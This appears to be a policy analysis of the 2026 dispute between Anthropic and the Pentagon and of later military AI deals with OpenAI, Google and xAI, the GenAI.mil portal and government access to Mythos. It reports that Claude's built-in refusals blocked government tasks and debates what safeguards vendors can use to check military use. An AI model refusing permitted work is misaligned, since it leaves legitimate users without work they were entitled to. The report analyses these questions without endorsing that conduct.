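That definition covers acts that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave two of the verbs their plain dictionary meanings, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains this reading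 in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The case against Anthropic follows directly from those meanings. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has arranged how the model operates. When the model refuses one of those tasks, it does not allow a use that the customer wants. The case does not require any intent to harm, because the majority held that the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

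The judges also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. They found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favours more regulation of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. They wrote that it is the job of the president and the secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology.

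Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She applied the same rules of interpretation, along with the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would be "not only a risk but a certainty".

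The statutory text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage". Henderson's warning about consequences seems to me harder to answer, since suppliers routinely sell software that does some things and not others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

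### Why the courts disagreed

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the statutes' wording. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law refers to any person who might "manipulate" a product. A judge could accept both Lin's reading of Section 3252 and Katsas's reading of the 2018 law without contradiction.

The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed a ban covering every agency and an order cutting Anthropic off from thousands of private companies, and she judged them as a whole. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion that applied to the Pentagon's own supply chain. It also had a different record, because the Pentagon had by then reconsidered that exclusion and sent Anthropic its decision in June. This may help explain why the judges thought the company had received a fair hearing. They also deferred to the Pentagon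 on national security more than Lin did.

None of this fully explains why the courts disagreed about speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, yet Lin saw punishment for criticism and the D.C. Circuit saw a response to a refused contract term. There is evidence for both views. Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic signed on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, so the contract clearly mattered. But a contract dispute does not explain why officials tried to stop unrelated companies from buying Claude for unrelated work. I find the D.C. Circuit's account plausible for the narrow exclusion it reviewed and Lin's more convincing for the wider orders.

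The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from the claim that restrictions built into Claude had blocked government tasks. In California, government lawyers relied on Claude's refusals at the CDC, but Lin saw no sign of malice in them. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit's majority observed that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Because the majority did not require a bad motive, the refusals counted against the company no matter how innocent or easy to fix they were.

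The evidence for a military danger is weaker than the majority implied. Katsas feared failed military operations, but the CDC is a civilian agency and was not using Claude Gov. Lin recorded that, apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The majority accepted a forecast, as courts often do in national security cases.

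The "any lawful use" clause that started the dispute also does not match this danger. It would have changed the contract but not the model, so Claude's trained refusals would have continued even if Anthropic had signed.

Neither ruling has settled the dispute. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November, after Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

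### What the contractual limits were worth

Anthropic's two bans applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from 2024 until the orders of February 2026. They evidently had some effect, since the department would hardly have spent months trying to remove terms that did not restrict it. But that effect depended on the Pentagon wanting to keep using Claude. Once officials decided they would rather lose the model than accept the bans, Anthropic could not hold them to the terms beyond a transition period.

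Winning in court does not stop the Pentagon from switching to a supplier that sets fewer restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. Lin's ruling gives the company roughly that position, since it protects Anthropic from punishment for its views but does not require the Pentagon to buy from it.

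The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it more expensive for a company to defend a limit on how its model is used. Exclusion costs a company more than a lost contract does, because the company also loses the contractors who build its model into their own military products and carries an official label that may frighten other customers. If insisting on a restriction can itself justify exclusion, the next supplier has to weigh those losses before it asks for one. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did several technology trade groups, including CCIA, which expects the ruling to create uncertainty for companies that want to sell to the military.

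Anthropic kept its freedom to refuse. It never signed the clause, and the government did not use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. It also kept its public business and its control over how it trains new models. Lin's ruling lifted the ban for civilian agencies, and by April officials were already discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company. It is unknown how secure Anthropic's freedom to refuse would be if the government invoked the Act.

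Anthropic no longer has any say over how the Pentagon uses AI. The Pentagon took little more than six months to move most of Claude's classified work to other suppliers' models, which Anthropic's bans do not cover. A company can refuse to let its own model be used for surveillance or autonomous killing, but it can prevent the activity itself only while the customer has no adequate substitute.

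## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks and those that followed

On 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published its account of the terms the next day. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI says the agreement still rules out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It also says it can enforce those limits better than Anthropic could because it runs the models itself. OpenAI has published only a few clauses of the contract, and most of them restate existing law.

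### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their deal quickly. On 23 February a source said they were "not close to getting a deal", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the agreement four days later, apparently before anyone had signed a formal contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026). About 70 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic. Altman soon told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

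OpenAI lists three uses that it rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Anthropic had insisted on only the first two. Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on the way it supplies the models:

- The models run only in the cloud and not on edge devices such as drones.
- OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards. These include classifiers, the programs that flag or block certain uses.
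- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

Amazon owns at least part of the cloud. In March OpenAI signed a contract to sell its models to defence and other agencies through Amazon's cloud unit, for both classified and unclassified work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026).

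### The March amendment

Critics immediately objected that the deal could allow domestic surveillance. The original clause on intelligence work protected only Americans' "private information". This wording would not have covered location records, browsing histories or financial details bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract.

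On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The parties had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported on it.

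OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. The company wrote that serving them would require "a new agreement", while Altman said it would take "a follow-on modification", which sounds like a smaller step. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company might consider working with the NSA in future, according to the San Antonio Observer.

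A Pentagon official told Axios the amendment proved that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon did accept, within days, a written limit on the kind of surveillance that worried Anthropic. It is unclear whether it had offered Anthropic the same wording. In July, Warren asked Pete Hegseth whether it had, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

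### Which limits go beyond existing law

| Limit | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|
| The model will not independently direct autonomous weapons | Little: it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control |
| The model will not take other high-stakes decisions | Little: it applies only where the same rules already require a person's approval |
| The Pentagon must test AI before using it in autonomous weapons | It restates a 2023 Pentagon directive, but citing the directive by date may preserve the 2023 version |
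| Intelligence work must respect Americans' privacy | It restates the Constitution, surveillance laws and an executive order |
| No domestic law enforcement | Little: there is an exception for whatever the law permits |
| No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with bought data | It appears to forbid some uses of bought data that are otherwise lawful |
| No use by defence intelligence agencies | It goes well beyond the law, but OpenAI has not published the wording |
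| Cloud-only deployment, safeguards run by OpenAI, cleared staff | These go well beyond the law, but OpenAI has not published the wording |

Restating the law in a contract gives OpenAI grounds to end the contract if the government breaks that law. But the clause on weapons is much narrower than OpenAI's summary of it. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren notes that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. If Pentagon officials decide that a weapon meets the directive without a person approving each strike, the clause gives OpenAI no clear basis to object.

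OpenAI responds that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, which its cloud-only deployment does not allow. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for choosing targets in advance, since a model in a data centre could draw up a list for weapons that then attack without further human input.

The surveillance clause also has gaps. Because it uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it does not cover information about Americans that analysts pick up while looking for something else. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, said the original agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance", as Fortune (2026) reported. He pointed to its reference to Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, including some that involve Americans. His objection is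 weaker while the intelligence agencies remain excluded.

The amendment also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might read it as banning only surveillance that is already illegal. The explicit mention of bought data suggests a broader ban, because it would add very little under the narrower reading.

Another objection is that the government can change the policies the contract cites, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives without asking Congress. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09 but not for the "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" they cite elsewhere. A critic quoted by Fortune said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the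 Pentagon from changing those policies. The unpublished part of the contract may settle the point, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it.

### Whether OpenAI can detect and stop a breach

The published clauses do not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice, Pentagon officials and their lawyers will decide first, because they give the model its tasks, and OpenAI can dispute only the uses it notices. If OpenAI saw a breach, it could end the contract or adjust its safeguards to block similar requests. A court might settle a disagreement, but a lawsuit over a secret operation would be slow and difficult.

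Amodei argued that most of these protections were for show. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, he called the deal "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He apparently wrote the memo within hours of the deal's announcement, according to Fortune (2026), and apologised after it leaked. Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost its Pentagon business, so his 80% figure is a rival's opinion rather than a measurement.

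There are still technical reasons to doubt that OpenAI can verify compliance with its limits. Neither a classifier nor the model itself can usually tell from a request whether it is part of a lawful search or mass surveillance. OpenAI's cleared staff could supply the missing context, but in its account the company does not say how many there are or which records they can read. If they found a breach, secrecy rules would limit what they could tell uncleared colleagues, and even more so what they could tell the public.

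OpenAI replies that other developers had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That description fits Claude Gov, whose use Anthropic could not see. If OpenAI's own account is accurate, it would be able to see more of how its models are used. But its weapons limit is narrower than Anthropic's, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare even where it was lawful, so OpenAI may be able to check for uses that its contract mostly allows.

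OpenAI's safeguards also give it the power to interfere with a model during a military operation, something the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. Anthropic had no remote access, but OpenAI says it can update safeguards on a system in use. A badly designed update could block a legitimate request at a critical moment. The unpublished terms may protect the Pentagon against this, or the Pentagon may simply trust OpenAI more. Either way, the Pentagon evidently did not consider remote access by a supplier unacceptable in itself.

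OpenAI might not be able to use this power freely. The contract allows the Pentagon all lawful uses but leaves OpenAI in control of safeguards that might block some of them, and the published clauses do not settle which term prevails. Since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, blocking a lawful use could also expose OpenAI to the same exclusion as Anthropic.

### xAI, Google and the agreements of May 2026

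Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement to use its model, Grok, on classified systems before OpenAI signed its own. A defence official confirmed xAI's agreement on 23 February. xAI accepted "all lawful use" of Grok and has not published any limits comparable to OpenAI's. Accepting "all lawful use" matters much more on classified networks than on ordinary ones, where staff mostly want help with things like slides, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

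Google followed on 27 April by amending an existing contract to allow its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. More of the contract's terms are public because The Information, a technology news outlet, obtained details. Under the contract, Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either, "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to PYMNTS. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, and the oversight condition might permit mass surveillance if someone supervises it.

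Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. It must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This requirement is the biggest difference from OpenAI's terms, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's terms as the more permissive of the two. If the reported terms are complete, Google could notice a use it dislikes but have no right to prevent it.

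More than 600 employees in Google's AI and cloud divisions signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai about the company's military work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to build drone swarms. Declining a project is more dependable than relying on the wording of its classified contract, because Google does not have to monitor the customer.

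On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. It named seven in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 and permit "lawful operational use", but the announcement gives no other contract terms.

| Company | What it brings | Known terms |
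|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Grok | "All lawful use" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's models | "All lawful purposes", with the limits above and control of its own safeguards |
| Google | Gemini | "Any lawful government purpose"; adjusts safeguards on request; no veto |
| Nvidia | AI models | "Lawful operational use" |
| Reflection | No publicly released model as of July 2026 | "Lawful operational use" |
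| Amazon and Microsoft | Cloud infrastructure | "Lawful operational use" |
| Oracle | AI capabilities on classified cloud networks | "Lawful use" |

The Pentagon has fewer suppliers of frontier models to choose from than the list suggests. Amazon and Microsoft provide infrastructure rather than models under these agreements, according to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026). The Pentagon depends mainly on OpenAI, Google and xAI for frontier models, but three suppliers are enough for it to move work away from one whose safeguards get in its way.

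### ChatGPT and Grok in Maven

ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for intelligence and targeting. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and users can compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The language models answer analysts' questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action.

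The system has grown quickly during the war in Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but he did not separate the language models' contribution from the rest of the system's. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credited the language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

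Replacing Claude as Maven's language model took months. In March Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). But on 10 September Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026).

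There is little good evidence on whether the new models work better. Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He had reason to praise Anthropic's replacements, because he had written the memorandum that supported excluding the company. While the Pentagon was still planning the move, an IT contractor told reporters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, according to Air Force Times. Such inconsistency would be a serious fault in targeting, because two analysts could ask the same question and reach different conclusions. Both accounts are impressions of different versions at different times.

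ChatGPT's use in Maven may also conflict with OpenAI's promise about intelligence agencies. CSIS lists parts of the intelligence community among the platform's users. Until this spring, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a defence agency that analyses satellite imagery, ran part of the wider Maven programme. Palantir may be withholding ChatGPT from intelligence agencies, or OpenAI and the Pentagon may have changed their contract since March. No public document supports either explanation.

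### A cloud service compared with a delivered model

| Power | Claude Gov, a delivered model | OpenAI's models, run in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The Pentagon or its contractors held the deployed copy | OpenAI keeps them in the cloud, probably on Amazon's servers |
| Shaping behaviour in training | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Setting permitted uses | Anthropic and its customers, with two firm bans | Mostly the government, through "all lawful purposes" |
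| Giving the model tasks | The agencies and their contractors | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Seeing the logs | The government side only | OpenAI says it can see enough to verify its limits |
| Cutting off access | Anthropic could only withhold later versions | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach |

Anthropic gave up technical control when it delivered a finished model, and depended on its contract. OpenAI gave up most of its say over permitted uses but kept a continuing technical role. OpenAI's position is stronger in principle, because a supplier that can see and block misuse does not have to rely on the customer's honesty, but in practice it depends on what OpenAI can see. In Maven, Palantir's software comes between OpenAI's model and the analyst, and OpenAI may receive only part of a task that Palantir's system has divided into steps.

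A supplier-run service also involves another organisation in secret work. Cleared OpenAI staff might notice an unlawful order that everyone in the chain of command had accepted. But they are neither elected nor under military command, and their employer could interrupt an operation by mistake. The Pentagon can keep the cloud service but remove much of this influence by requiring a supplier to change its safeguards on request, as Google has reportedly agreed to do.

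The Pentagon may also come to own more of the infrastructure. It has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme to build data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. In its own data centres, it could adapt models to classified data and run them in buildings that no supplier controls. OpenAI's remaining influence would then depend on whether its contract still let it hold the weights and run the safeguards there.

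## ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for the whole US military

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's web portal for using AI on unclassified work. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors may use it to access versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Of all the cases, this one fits worst with the idea that the state keeps frontier AI for a privileged few, because access is so wide and some of the tools are worse than those the public can buy. But we can't tell from the number of people with access who chooses the models, who can read what staff type, or who could run thousands of AI agents.

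### From one model to three

The Pentagon opened the portal on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Gemini for Government. Some staff had no warning. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Pete Hegseth's message to the workforce made clear that it was official. He wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

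Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute over usage limits kept Claude out, and the other two arrived late. The Pentagon signed its agreement for Grok in December 2025. OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, and in June one of its officials still expected it to launch in early July. Both products went live on 31 August, as ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. The Pentagon lists Starshield AI as the supplier of Grok.

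The portal is mainly for office work. OpenAI suggested that logisticians could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance records, and that Northern Command, which defends North America, could use it to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat. These remarks apply only to the portal. ChatGPT and Grok also run inside Maven, the military's targeting platform, under the separate agreements for classified networks.

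### How many people use it

Before the GenAI.mil portal opened, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, often on tools that military laboratories had built. Within two months the portal had 1.1 million users, DefenseScoop reported. Growth then slowed. The total reached 1.5 million in June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), and 1.7 million by the end of August.

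The most recent figures conflict. On 22 September James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal. He estimated that about 500,000 of them, one in six of the whole workforce, used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that higher figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in its entire history, so at least one figure is wrong or out of date. Mazol's total is more likely to be old, because it matches the one the Pentagon published on 31 August, before ChatGPT and Grok had time to attract users.

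Most of these totals count anyone who has logged in once as a user. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the June figure as daily users, but that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's estimate three months later. Prompt counts give a better idea of how much people used the portal in its first months. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported official figures of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, which is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. Some people used it far more, so the typical user must have entered fewer prompts than that.

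The totals also partly reflect pressure from managers. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the portal, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Another official told Vincent that members of their team could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. People who use a tool because their boss insists may still find it useful, but the number of logins doesn't measure that.

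### What the military versions add

The main advantage of the military versions is that staff may give them sensitive documents. The Pentagon has approved all three products at Impact Level 5, which covers protected but unclassified information. Staff may not put such information into the ordinary commercial products. For example, a procurement officer may use the portal to summarise a confidential bid.

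To get that approval, the supplier and the Pentagon have to set up the model in an environment separate from the commercial service. A former defence official told Nextgov the process was "arduous". Officials have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break into it or the model could get out.

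OpenAI also said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data on the portal stay in the government environment and that it does not use them to train its "public or commercial models". This keeps the Pentagon's documents from surfacing in somebody else's chatbot. Read literally, the statement would still allow OpenAI or the Pentagon to train a model for government customers on the data.

There is much less evidence that the portal's models refuse fewer requests than the public ones. OpenAI said its safeguards on GenAI.mil operate in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". That phrase could mean that the company removed some refusals, or only that it did not expect its normal safeguards to interfere with lawful office work. The draft contract that called for "minimal refusal rates" concerned OpenAI's "Mission Models", and it is unclear whether ChatGPT Mil is one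 of them.

The three products otherwise resemble their commercial versions.

| Product | On the portal since | Features the Pentagon has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | Chat, answers based on documents the user supplies, answers checked against Google Search |
| ChatGPT Mil | 31 August 2026 | Chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs, which are versions a user sets up for a recurring task |
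| Grok for Government | 31 August 2026 | Several levels of reasoning, lasting projects, and reusable "playbooks" for common tasks |

Staff can choose between them. One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

### Where official tools lag behind public ones

The anonymous official estimated in September that Claude at home was much faster than government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it probably reflects tasks that suit Claude well. The official's reasons are more informative. The official said GenAI.mil lacked a programming interface (API), which would let other software send work to a model automatically, and also told Vincent, "I can't build agents."

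The last point seems to contradict the Pentagon's own figures. In April Glassman said staff had built 100,000 agents on the portal in about two weeks, and in June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote of "hundreds of thousands". In July the Pentagon was also teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

Both accounts could be true if "agent" means something different in each. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use ChatGPT Mil to automate repeated chores such as filling in travel forms. An assistant with saved instructions for such a chore may count as an agent in official statistics. The official was probably thinking of software that reads email, opens files and works through a long task across several programs, which is hard to build without an API. Many of the portal's agents also seem to have done little. As of May, staff had built at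 least 100,000 agents and the Pentagon had counted about 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine per agent.

Official tools also lag because of delays. ChatGPT Mil launched more than six months after it was announced, and public models improve considerably in that time. The Department of War did not name the underlying model version in its release, so outsiders cannot measure the gap directly. The department said it would add features over time.

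A shortage of computing power may be harder to fix. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, told the conference where Mazol spoke that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted the department to choose the right size of model for each job to reduce running costs. For many staff, that could mean a smaller model than paying members of the public use.

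It is unclear whether the official's complaints still hold. Stanley said on 22 September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. That suggests that, less than two weeks after the complaint appeared, the Pentagon had recognised the problem but not solved it.

Even if the gap persists, it affects some work more than other work. Someone writing software from public information may be much better off using a public chatbot at home. But sensitive budget documents can't go into a public chatbot, so the alternative to the portal is revising them by hand.

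### Who runs the portal

GenAI.mil widened access to AI but also centralised control over it. Before the portal opened, different parts of the armed forces had developed their own tools. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have since adopted the portal as their preferred AI system, so one set of officials now decides which models most of the workforce can use.

Those officials answer to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. His office includes the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which led the launch, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). He also oversees the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Because of his dispute with Anthropic, more than 3 million people never got Claude on the portal, including the official who pays for it at home and evidently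 would have liked it at work.

Users can choose among three suppliers, but only among the models the Pentagon allows. Someone who distrusts an answer from Grok can put the same question to Gemini. The Pentagon gains more from the competition than users do, as it does on the classified networks. A department official told Vincent that the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single company.

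Less information is public about the records. The Pentagon can count prompts, uploaded documents and agent sessions across the portal, so it collects at least some data on use centrally. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the system keeps chat histories, and only people with a common access card, the military's identity card, can log in. Officials could therefore probably trace a prompt to the person who typed it. Investigators could use such records to catch someone misusing a model, but a manager could also use them to see which employees were asking about whistleblower protections. Prompts can be counted without anyone reading them, and it is unclear who in the department may read them.

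The missing API also matters because a person who has to type each request into a chat window can supervise only so much work. Someone with programming access can send a model thousands of tasks at once and have software collect the results. If the department gives that access to a few technical offices, they could do far more with the same models than the other 3 million people with a login. If it gives everyone API access, somebody will still have to decide whose agents run first, because computing power is short.

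Glassman described a task in which AI made up for missing staff. His directorate owed Congress a report, but the team responsible had fewer people available after the department lost many employees through a resignation programme. He told the team to use GenAI.mil and do the best it could. A week later, its members told him the report was the best they had written in five years. Glassman is an enthusiast, and the claim about quality cannot be checked because he did not identify the report. The team also still included people who could have objected to the report's contents. But a smaller staff did finish the work, and some people who fear a concentration of power worry about what happens if AI allows staff numbers to keep falling.

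Wide access may also work against the concentration of control. Hundreds of thousands of people who use these models nearly every day will have a fair idea of what the models can do and where they fail. They would be harder to mislead about an AI system than colleagues who had never used one, and some might recognise an improper use.

How much that helps depends on whether they can see the use in question. Mazol said the department would bring frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programmes, which are secret projects open only to people with specific approval. Most of the portal's users will have no access to those programmes, however well they know the models.

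## Early government access to Mythos and other unreleased models

A few agencies were using an unreleased model while most Pentagon staff were waiting for versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the public already had. By April 2026 the NSA had Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was holding back because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the following months, the government began vetting other new models before release and took a growing part in deciding which companies could use them first.

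### Mythos Preview at the NSA and CISA

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It offered the model only through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers did. At the time, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk. But by 16 April the White House was discussing the use of Mythos in government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using it.

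The NSA was one of about 40 organisations with access to Mythos and was scanning its own systems for flaws, according to eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic's Mythos AI Despite 'Supply Chain Risk' Designation*. Anthropic later expanded Glasswing to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The NSA therefore had access before the public did, but so did many private companies and some foreign organisations.

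An agency that spies on foreign networks can use a model that finds security weaknesses for attack as well as defence. Current and former officials told the New York Times in August that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and was evaluating how well the model found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) summarises that report and adds that the NSA has "carveouts" with Anthropic. The terms of those carveouts are not public.

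The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June and still had no clear guidance from the White House a week later, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Although Anthropic had released the model for defensive work, the National Security Agency had it at least seven weeks before CISA got full access.

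Despite Anthropic's restrictions, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor in April, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. The entry mentions no actual harm.

### The executive order of June 2026

Because of Mythos, the White House decided that it needed an early look at other powerful models too. In the week of 27 April, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a review. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The administration was also debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should run the testing.

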